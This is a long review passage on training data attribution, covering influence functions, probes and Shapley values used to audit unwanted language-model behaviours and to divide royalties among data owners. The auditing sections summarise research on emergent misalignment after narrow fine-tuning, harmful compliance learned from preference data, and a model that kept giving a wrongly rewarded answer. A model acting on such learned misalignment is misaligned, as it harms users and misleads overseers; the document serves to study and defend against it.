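Sampling makes it risky to draw conclusions from what is missing from the results, since the most influential document may lie outside the sample. When Kreer and colleagues tried one of Grosse and colleagues' queries on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they searched only 400 candidate texts, and both EK-FAC and their own Bayesian method gave poor results. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings also sometimes gave different results. TrackStar's complete search avoids the sampling problem, but its projected gradients took up 87 terabytes, and its main results concern only short factual statements.

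Researchers who read the top documents still have to choose which ones to show. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and said they did not know whether such passages reflected errors or real influence. Some of their published examples ranked second, third or fourth. They also paid readers to summarise the top passages for seven queries, and the readers found most of them relevant. But people can often find a connection between two texts once they know that a program has linked them. A fairer test would mix in low-scoring passages without telling readers which were which.

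All three studies also computed their scores from the end of a single training run. Gradients at that point may not reflect what the model learned from a document earlier in training, and in *MathaMAGICal*, the rankings of individual texts were barely consistent from one run to another. Broad patterns, such as the importance of worked procedures, are probably more stable than the rank of any one document.

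The largest recent study, in which Li and colleagues applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model in 2026, does not fill these gaps because they searched only fine-tuning data. Dai and colleagues' retraining experiments on pretraining data, and those used to test STRIDE, involved models with at most 1.38 billion parameters.

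## Use in auditing unwanted behaviour

Most of the studies of large pretrained models end with a ranked list of documents. Auditors of unwanted behaviour use such a list to decide what to change in the training data, then retrain the model to test whether the change worked. All the retraining audits described here concern fine-tuning data, because repeating fine-tuning takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

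### The steps and the access they need

A full audit has six steps:

1. Choose a measurable form of the behaviour, such as the loss on a set of unwanted answers. This choice can change which examples rank highest.
2. Score every training example for its effect on that measure.
3. Read the highest-scoring examples and look for a plausible cause.
4. Remove or edit a group of them. As a control, do the same to an equal number of random examples.
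5. Retrain from the same starting model on each version of the data.
6. Measure the behaviour on new prompts, and check that the model has kept its general abilities and still answers harmless requests.

The first step needs only the model's outputs. Influence functions need the training examples and the model's weights, which are used to compute gradients. Methods that compare internal activations need the same access but less computation. Using a second language model to grade each example requires only the data. Retraining requires the data, the starting checkpoint and the training recipe. The table shows who has each of these.

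| Kind of model | Outputs | Weights and gradients | Training data | Starting checkpoint and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, such as Claude | Public | Developer only | Developer only | Developer only |
| Open weights, such as Llama | Public | Public | Developer only | Partly public |
| Fully open, such as Olmo | Public | Public | Public | Public |

For closed models, outsiders get only descriptions of the data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the Claude 4 data as a "proprietary mix" of web pages, non-public third-party data, contractors' work, data from users who opted in and text generated by Anthropic. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic released its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Nobody can compute an influence score from a summary, because the calculation requires the training example's text.

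A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data can audit the fine-tuning stage in full. Outside researchers mostly use Olmo, because its developer, the non-profit institute Ai2 (2026), publishes the model's training data, intermediate checkpoints, recipes and evaluations.

### Finding mislabelled data

The oldest auditing use of influence functions in machine learning is finding mislabelled examples. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) credits Koh and Liang with doing this in 2017 and improving accuracy. Other researchers used influence functions in 2020 to expose misleading patterns in training data. In 2025, a robot-learning project used them to find harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

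A common way to find wrong labels is to make each training example its own query, as in the TracIn test. The influence score is then (1/n) g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_z. A wrong label often gets a high score because it is inconsistent with the other examples. In the three-point regression, the scores are 0.03 for (1, 1), 0.47 for (2, 2) and 0.74 for (3, 6). If the 6 was a typing error for 3, the mislabelled example ranks first.

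A person still has to check each label, because rare examples that the model needs can also score highly.

### A complete audit of preference training

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability research company Goodfire, reports an audit of Olmo 2 7B that covers all six steps. One stage of the model's training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model was much more likely to comply with a harmful request if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It still refused without the instruction.

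The researchers built a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations. For each of 150 generated prompts, they subtracted the activations on the refusal given before DPO from those on the harmful answer given after it, then averaged the differences. They then computed the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe. In the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

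They changed the data in three ways, repeated DPO and measured harmful responses to 120 prompts from real users.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No loss in mathematics or instruction following, and no extra refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Small drop in mathematics |
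| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% | No drop in mathematics |

The probe worked better than a language-model judge or LESS, the method based on gradient similarity, when 30,000 pairs were removed. The judge and LESS did better for the smallest removal. Scoring the data with the finished probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. The probe only measures how closely a training pair resembles the behaviour, so the evidence that the removed pairs contributed to the behaviour comes from the retraining.

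### Attributing a direction inside the model

A single unwanted answer contains much besides the unwanted trait, and an influence function may trace the wrong part. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query loss with the activation of a trait. Let v be a direction that represents the trait at one layer of the model, and let a(x) be the activations there on a text x. The activation of the trait is f_v(x) = vᵀa(x), and removing a training example z should lower it by about

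−(1/n) ∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

This is the usual formula with ∇f_v in place of g_q. The sign changes because a higher activation means more of the trait, whereas a higher loss means the model is less likely to give the answer.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster approximations that need no gradients. Projection Difference ranks training examples by vᵀ(a_train − a_own), where a_train comes from the training response and a_own from the response the model would have given before fine-tuning. Vector Filter ranks them by vᵀa_train alone.

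The researchers tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The four datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics, each mixed half and half with good examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture, and a language-model judge rated how "evil" the resulting models' answers were.

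Removing the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuning again substantially lowered the rating on every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on all of them. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a rating of about 1% with the full dataset and about 10% with only the selected examples. Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four datasets. Results for sycophancy and for Llama-3.1-8B were broadly similar.

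Concept Influence is no faster than standard influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with standard influence functions, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. Only Vector Filter is over 20 times faster than the standard method, and it is less reliable when the training data do not closely resemble the behaviour under study. On the faulty mathematics data, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, probably because a single wrong sum does not activate the "evil" direction much, even if training on many of them strengthens the trait.

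Vector Filter did best on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

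An auditor who has found influential examples can delete them, change their weight or rewrite them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these options for abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight or replaced its responses, and retrained with the same data order.

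Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved the behaviour in the opposite direction to the prediction. Trying other weights did not help. When the researchers kept the prompts but rewrote the responses as abstentions, the models abstained more, and when they rewrote them as confident answers, the models abstained less. Rewriting random examples had much smaller effects.

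They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in Olmo 2 7B. The table covers the examples with the highest predicted support for refusal. WildJailbreak and HarmBench measure resistance to harmful requests, and XSTest measures whether a model refuses too much. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
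| Delete | Highest-scoring | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight | Highest-scoring | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Highest-scoring | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Highest-scoring | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
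| Rewrite as compliance | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight slightly weakened refusal. Rewriting them as refusals improved both safety scores but halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to refusals of harmless requests, but rewriting the examples to teach compliance lowered the XSTest score just as much, so such refusals may not explain the whole drop.

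Rewriting also adds new training signals, so a strong effect does not show that the original responses caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction and use the scores only to choose which examples to rewrite. On WildJailbreak, teaching compliance through random examples did almost as much harm as teaching it through the selected ones.

### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

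In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that Olmo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning, including bold formatting, a politically liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. To save compute, they trained low-rank adapters on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full dataset. They scored the examples with EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a language-model judge, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained.

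For most behaviours, with the exception of refusal, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. Phrases like "your feelings are valid" appeared in under 0.2% of the documents, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use them less. Filtering with probes also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model behaved like the original on all the other measures too, which showed that the fine-tuning had largely failed. The researchers would have missed this if they had measured only the target behaviour.

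One study tested its methods by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, it then removed the 6,000 examples that method ranked highest.

| Selection method | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
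| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The methods could therefore find a concentrated cause, although EK-FAC did little better than chance at reducing the behaviour. EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than activation differences did, but left twice as many misaligned answers, so the share of bad examples a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining as a test of how well it works.

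Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already taught most of the seven behaviours, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues note that their own tests have a related limit, because a model may acquire a property by combining many examples, so that no filtered set isolates it.

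The result for bold text is in dispute. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training data, and the model used bold in as many answers as before. A commenter on their post ran a quick replication with Claude, in which removing the markers from the right data did reduce the use of bold. In the replication, 69% of answers contained bold text before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the post, perhaps because the questions differed.

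### Tracing refusal through internal features

Deleting an example may have side effects if it taught the model several things at once. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to separate these effects for refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, and kept 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. A linear regression then predicted the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". Its coefficients are

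W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where X holds the feature activations on a set of test prompts, Y holds the log-probabilities and λ limits the size of the coefficients.

For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers took one training step and estimated how W would change. The step can change how strongly prompts activate the features (X) or how likely the model is to refuse (Y), and the method separates these two effects. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, and between descriptions of religious groups and refusal. It weakened the link between copyright questions and refusal.

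The researchers flagged examples whose main effect was on an unrelated feature, had people review them, and retrained without those the reviewers confirmed. They tested each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Without automatically selected examples | 96 | 36 |
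| Without examples confirmed by reviewers | 96 | 28 |

Human review raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over training on all the data, or nine prompts out of 200. Habibi and colleagues ran no matched random removals, used one random seed and drew the selection and test prompts from overlapping pools, so the gain may not come from the method. The regression is also a rough model of refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted the model's choice 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

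### What developers report

Goodfire audited Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo, and Ai2, Olmo's developer, has published an account of the work. According to Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*, DPO on Dolci improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. Ai2 describes how the researchers traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance, then tested targeted changes to the data. The method also predicted changes that nobody had thought to measure, such as a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

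Such predictions can come before any training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, compared the activations on preferred and rejected responses with directions that represent values. They predicted from the dataset alone how DPO would change the values of Olmo 3 7B, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Both projects used activation methods, and neither shows that influence functions would have worked as well.

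There is less public evidence about closed models. In the summary of its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the interpretability methods it tried, but not influence functions. The list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may have used influence functions elsewhere. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* describes one odd behaviour that Anthropic traced to training. The model kept working out that the answer to a simple problem was 24 but then giving 48, because training had wrongly rewarded 48. An audit that scored only training texts could miss a faulty reward like this.

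### Conclusions before and after retraining

Before retraining a model, an auditor can use influence scores to choose which training examples to read first, and reading them can establish what the data contain. For example, researchers have proposed using the scores to find out whether a high benchmark result comes from test questions in the training set. Finding the questions there proves that the data are contaminated, but auditors can measure how much they raised the result only by training a model without them. Another proposal is to trace false historical claims to state propaganda or slanted news coverage. Finding propaganda among the highest-ranked examples would support that explanation but not prove it.

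Retraining with a random control can show how much removing a particular group of examples changes the behaviour. The result applies to the group as a whole and to that training recipe, and a small effect needs to be tested with several random seeds. If the behaviour persists, the remaining data or an earlier training stage may be enough to produce it.

### Disagreement between methods

When auditors don't retrain the model, their findings can depend heavily on which attribution method they use. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven language models on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. Different types of method agreed little in how they ranked the training data, whichever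 model the researchers used.

They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test on which chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with text embeddings.

Methods in the same family can also give different results. Gradient rankings with and without the Hessian had almost no correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a reversed ranking counts as a good predictor. The two rankings may therefore have been similar for some queries and nearly reversed for others. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, Concept Influence and standard influence functions had correlations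 of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports a claim, even after others had failed to. A developer accused of using a harmful source could report a method that ranks the source low, while the accuser reports one that ranks it high. Auditors can limit this by fixing the behaviour measure, method and damping before they compute any scores, and by publishing results from more than one family of methods. If the methods still select different examples, auditors can retrain the model without each set in turn to see which removal changes the behaviour more.

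## Use in pricing and paying for data

A company that pays rights holders for each generated song or article has to rely on influence scores because, unlike an auditor, it can't retrain the model to check them before every payment. Errors in the scores shift money from one rights holder to another, whereas they would only waste an auditor's reading time.

### What a score needs before money can follow it

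Payments should add up to the amount available, but the influence scores for any query add up to zero because the training gradients cancel at a minimum of the training loss. In the three-point regression, the scores for the query (2, 2) are +0.118, +0.472 and −0.590. The company therefore has to set the total by some other rule and can use the scores only to divide it up.

The company also needs a rule for negative scores. Few rights holders would agree to owe money because their work made an output less likely, so the simplest choice is to treat negative scores as zero. In the regression, (1, 1) would then get 20% of the money and (2, 2) would get 80%, compared with 14% and 86% if the company used the effects measured by refitting. This rule also pays sources for noise in their scores. Suppose a source contributes nothing and its score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation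 σ. Positive errors earn it money and negative errors cost it nothing, so it is credited with about 0.4σ on average.

Payments should also be stable between training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, rankings of the same blocks of text barely agreed when only the random seed changed. A writer paid on such rankings could earn a lot from one version of a model and almost nothing from another trained on the same data.

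Duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose two owners hold copies, A and A′, of the same recording. Either copy adds 10 to the model's value, both together still add only 10, and a third recording, B, adds 6 more. The table compares leave-one-out payments with payments based on the Shapley value, which is a contributor's average added value over all the orders in which contributors could join.

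| Recipient | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Shapley value after A's owner uploads a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of A | 0 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Owner of A′ | 0 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Owner of B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 16 | 16 |

Suppose the training set contains two copies, A and A′, of the most valuable recording. Under leave-one-out pricing, neither copy earns anything, because the model can do without either one as long as it has the other. Attribution decay, in which the effect of removing any single source shrinks as the training set grows, would extend this problem to more and more sources. The Shapley value avoids the problem by averaging what a recording adds over every order in which the recordings could join the training set. A joins before A′ in half the orders and adds 10 to the model's value, and joins after A′ in the other half and adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 5.

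But the Shapley value gives owners a reason to upload copies. If A's owner uploaded nine copies in total, they would collect 9 of the 10 and leave 1 for the owner of A′. Treating each owner as one contributor, however many files they upload, restores the even split, but an owner could register the extra copies under another name. The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish an original from a pirated copy, so it would pay the pirate as much as the artist.

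Besides copying data, sellers can game a payment scheme by manipulating the data they supply. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that such manipulation can substantially inflate attribution-based payments. A buyer therefore can't assume that a high score reflects useful data.

### Data Shapley

According to the survey by Deng and colleagues, Ghorbani and Zou and, separately, Jia and colleagues applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on the subset S. For N sources, the Data Shapley value of source z is

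φ_z = (1/N) Σ [ U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S) ] / C(N−1, |S|),

where the sum covers every subset S that leaves out z, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size. The formula averages the effect of adding z over subsets of each size, then averages over the sizes.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing payment among data sources that has all four of the following properties. The payments add up to the total value. Two sources with the same effect on every subset of the other sources get the same payment. A source that never changes the result gets nothing. A source's payment for several queries together is the sum of its payments for each query.

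Computing exact Shapley values for data sources requires training a model on every subset of the sources, which means more than a million models for 20 sources. Researchers can sample subsets instead, but even that takes too many training runs for a large model. Training randomness also makes the values unstable when each source is a single example.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing the value created at each training step. Suppose step t uses a batch of examples. The value of a subset S of that batch is how far the query loss would have fallen if only S had contributed to the update:

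v_t(S) = ℓ(q, θ_t) − ℓ(q, θ_t − η_t Σ g_z), summed over z in S,

where η_t is the learning rate divided by the batch size. In-Run Data Shapley computes the Shapley value for each step and adds up the results. The scores add up to the total fall in the query loss during training, so they satisfy the requirement that influence scores fail.

One step changes the parameters very little, so a simple approximation can replace v_t. To first order, the examples' effects add up, and the Shapley value of z is just its own share:

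**first-order score = Σ η_t g_qᵀ g_z, over the steps that use z.**

This is the sum that TracIn estimates from a few checkpoints. A second-order version subtracts

(η_t² / 2) g_zᵀ H_q Σ g_j

at each step, where H_q is the Hessian of the query loss and the sum covers the whole batch. The correction lowers the score of an example when others in the batch push the model the same way, so duplicates share the credit. It doesn't apply to copies in different batches. When Wang and colleagues tested the approximations on GPT-2, the first-order version was generally within 10% of the true change in loss at a step, and the second-order version was within 4%.

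The first-order calculation adds almost nothing to training time. For a linear layer with inputs a and output gradients d, the dot product of two examples' gradients is (a₁ᵀa₂)(d₁ᵀd₂). Ordinary training already computes all four vectors, so the program can skip building each example's full gradient. The second-order version takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Both are over 30 times faster than computing each gradient separately.

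In the three-step regression run, the loss on (2, 2) falls from 2 to 0.310, a drop of 1.690. The second-order scores are 0.090 for (1, 1), 0.359 for (2, 2) and 1.241 for (3, 6), which add up to exactly this drop because the loss is quadratic. The first-order scores add up to 3.295, almost twice the drop, because the steps are large. Payment based on the second-order scores would give (3, 6) 73% of the total for pulling the slope up from zero, although a fully trained model would do better on this query if (3, 6) were left out of the training data.

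The scores also depend on how long training runs. If training continued at the same learning rate after reaching the minimum, each extra step would lower the score of (3, 6) by 0.276 and raise the scores of the other two points by a combined 0.276, without changing the model. A contract based on these scores would have to specify the training schedule as well as the formula.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, trained on the uncopyrighted part of the Pile, a large collection of text. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. When the researchers removed these texts and retrained the model, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less. This is good evidence that the scores can identify a large group of unhelpful texts, but it doesn't test the payment for any one text.

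Wang and colleagues also studied whether a text can contribute to an output that doesn't resemble it. They took a Wikipedia article about a musician and used GPT-4 to write stories on a similar topic. The article ranked about 142nd among 320,000 training texts by second-order score, compared with 292nd by influence functions and about 20,900th by BM25 keyword matching. They conclude that some owners should receive royalties for outputs that don't resemble their work. But a high rank doesn't show that the contribution is large, and they did not retrain the model without the article.

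The main practical obstacle to using the method for royalties is that it needs the queries before training starts, while a royalty service has to explain outputs that users request later. Saved checkpoints allow a rough workaround. The fast calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, though *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the method to Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based.

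### A royalty scheme for generated works

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Wang, Deng and colleagues turn the Shapley value into a royalty for each generated work. Let p_S(x) be the probability that a model trained on the data of the owners in S would generate the work x from the same prompt. The value of those owners' data is

v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ],

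where p_∅ comes from a model trained only on public-domain data. Each owner's royalty share is

φᵢ / Σ φⱼ,

where φᵢ is the owner's Shapley value and negative values count as zero.

The developer also needs a share. One option is to treat the developer as a contributor without whom the data are worth nothing. In the example with A, A′ and B, the developer would then get 9.67 of the 16, B's owner 3, and the owners of A and A′ 1.67 each. Duplicates raise the developer's share because the developer needs only one copy.

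The researchers tested the scheme with four painters, four brands whose logos they used, and five collections of text. With so few owners, they could fine-tune a model on the different combinations of their data. The owner whose style matched the image generally received the largest share, and when a prompt mixed several painters' styles, the scheme divided the money among them. For medical text, the two collections of medical papers had the highest values, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

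When the model was prompted for the logo of a brand absent from all four owners' data, the owners received nearly equal shares. The researchers consider this sensible because no owner had a special claim. But the formula divides the full royalty even when every contribution is close to zero, so tiny differences, or noise, could decide who gets the money. Paying only owners whose contribution reaches a set minimum would prevent this.

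To save computation, a company could score a random sample of outputs and divide all its revenue according to the average shares. The researchers expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, because small owners' shares would be low and noisy. They assume that owners are honest and leave the problem of copied data unsolved.

### Influence, similarity and records of use in commercial services

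Music platforms already divide revenue by rules that don't require estimating influence. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, describe two. Spotify pools its revenue and pays in proportion to streams. YouTube uses its Content ID system to recognise music in uploaded videos and gives the music's owners part of the revenue from those videos. Both rules depend on an observable event, a stream or a match. Generating a song produces no such event for the training recordings, because the model doesn't play them.

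Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, a guide from a music-industry research group, groups AI music companies by how they decide what to pay rights holders. Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence at the level of the model. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide split revenue by how much data each rights holder supplied. That amount is easy to verify, but rights holders earn the same whether or not their recordings helped the model. Influence tracking could tie payment to each recording's effect, but rights holders can't judge its accuracy unless the company publishes its method and tests it by retraining the model without some of the recordings.

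Similarity is easier to measure than influence and may be enough to identify near-copies. But *Computational Copyright* reports that similarity agreed with influence for the most influential recordings but poorly overall, so a royalty based on similarity would miss much of what the model had used. Finding the right recordings is also difficult. In *TrueMuse* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-music models, methods that compare audio representations put only about 36% of the correct clips in their top ten when the clips shared a musician, and about 10% when they shared a genre.

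The company Neutune avoids estimating influence by recording what goes into each generation. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's generator, MixAudio, which takes recordings instead of text prompts. For each instrumental part, the user supplies a short recording to guide the sound and can add existing parts of the track for context. The system stores which recordings it used for each part. It credits the guiding recording to the owners of the recording, and the parts added for context to the owners of the composition.

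To check that the inputs mattered, Kim and colleagues replaced one input at a time. With a new sound recording, the output's similarity in timbre to that recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89, while its harmony still followed the original context. With a new context, the harmony followed the new music and the timbre hardly changed. This test gives direct evidence of the inputs' effect without retraining.

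The record does not cover the licensed recordings that trained MixAudio. Kim and colleagues searched the training data for recordings that the outputs reproduced but that weren't listed as inputs, and listeners confirmed only rare cases. But training recordings can influence an output without reappearing in it. Kim and colleagues consider influence estimates too unreliable for royalties and suggest handling payment for training separately. Sony AI's unlearning experiments address the influence of training recordings, but they don't show that the resulting scores are accurate enough to base payments on.

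### Applying measured errors to a payment

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, measured how accurate such payments would be. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model for audio, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different artist's tracks each time. They measured an artist's contribution to a generated clip by how much the loss on that clip rose when the artist's tracks were left out.

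Zhang and colleagues compared these contributions with scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK for each of 200 clips. The average rank correlation across artists was only 0.05 for both methods. The ordinary correlation, which also reflects the size of the differences, was 0.19 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for D-TRAK.

Suppose one clip earns $22 for the 22 artists, an average of $1 each. Suppose also that fair payments would vary around that average with a standard deviation of 60 cents, and that the company scales the EK-FAC scores to have the same spread. An artist whose score is one standard deviation above average receives $1.60. With a correlation of 0.188 between scores and fair payments, that artist's fair payment averages $1.11, so the overpayment averages 49 cents. An artist whose score is one standard deviation below average is underpaid by 49 cents on average.

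| Payment rule | Typical error per artist |
|---|---|
| Equal payments | 60 cents |
| Payments that follow the scores in full | 76 cents |
| Equal payments, adjusted slightly by the scores | 59 cents |

Paying artists fully according to the scores is therefore worse than paying them equally, and under these assumptions it would be better only if the correlation exceeded 0.5. The third rule shrinks each artist's difference from the average to 19% of its size, which is the best a linear rule can do with these scores, but it saves only about a cent.

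Random errors in the scores would partly cancel over thousands of clips, but consistent errors would not. For six of the 22 artists with EK-FAC, and three with D-TRAK, the scores tended to fall as the artist's true contribution rose. If payments followed the scores, these artists would tend to earn more from clips to which they had contributed less. Some of these negative correlations may be due to chance, since most artists' correlations were not clearly different from zero. Zhang and colleagues also trained only one model without each catalogue, so training randomness may have lowered the measured accuracy.

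Han and colleagues found that part of the scores was common to all outputs, which would also lead to individual works being overpaid. This common part accounted for 1% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the method and the music model. For one model, it was 40% with gradient dot products and 4% with TRAK. Using cosine similarity to remove the effect of large gradients hardly changed the 40%, because the common part came mainly from a direction that the outputs' gradients shared.

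Some of that money may still be deserved. Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training segments with the highest common scores and fine-tuned the model again. This made the model less likely to produce its earlier outputs in general, and the drop was larger than when they removed random segments. A company could therefore pay a standing fee for a recording's contribution to the whole model and base royalties for particular works only on the rest of the score.

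The choice of method can affect payments even when two methods rank artists equally well. In Zhang and colleagues' test, EK-FAC's scores were typically about 8,000 times the size of the measured effects, while D-TRAK's were about five times. A fixed price per point of score would therefore produce very different bills. Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores removes a scale error that affects every artist equally, but the errors also differed between artists.

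Other tests are more favourable. *Computational Copyright* reports a reasonably high correlation between gradient-based scores and retraining on subsets of music data. For a model that generates notes instead of audio, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, report linear datamodeling scores from 0.089 for gradient dot products to 0.318 for TRAK with ten models. These tests remove many pieces at once, which makes the effects easier to predict than one artist's contribution to one clip. On a larger audio model, Han, Panahi and Tatar found that some methods returned nearly the same tracks for every query.

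Zhang and colleagues use their measurements to compare royalties with fixed fees. Their rule sets the royalty rate at

I / α, limited to between 0 and 1,

where I measures how well an artist's scores predict the true contributions and α measures how much the artist dislikes uncertain income. At α = 2, none of the 22 artists had scores accurate enough for a mainly royalty-based contract. A second test with 100 artists, using LoGra and TRAK on a model that generates notes, also favoured fixed fees. To close half of the gap to perfect attribution, the ratio of signal to noise would have to improve 25 to 40 times.

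In the same economic model, a company that only maximises profit always prefers a fixed fee, even when the scores have no measurement error, because royalties make artists' income uncertain and the company has to compensate them for that. Royalties become attractive only when someone also values matching payment to contribution.

### Citations, collective payment and compensation for losses

The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution need only be fit for purpose, since music royalties already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect scores. However, sampling more radio broadcasts gives a more accurate estimate of how often songs were played, whereas scoring more outputs does not correct a consistent error in influence scores, which estimate how a model trained on different data would have behaved.

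Crediting sources is easier when a system looks them up while answering. In *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), published by Creative Commons, Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan argue that missing credit is not an inevitable result of how AI works. Claude can link claims to passages it has retrieved, and the company Pleias builds small models that answer from retrieved sources and quote them. Hardinges and Bejan accept that systems often omit credit in practice. In one study, leading search-enabled models gave no attribution in over 30% of responses.

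The citations that a retrieval system attaches to its answers could support payments for retrieved articles, because the system can record which ones it used. They don't measure how much the model learned from its training data. If payments were based on citations alone, a publisher whose archive was used to train the model to write about medicine would earn nothing from an answer that cites only another publisher's article.

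Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes paying for training collectively. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of their revenue from those sales into a single fund. In return, rights holders could no longer exclude individual publicly available works from training, though they could still put work behind a paywall and license it separately. Most of the fund would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and others that maintain public content.

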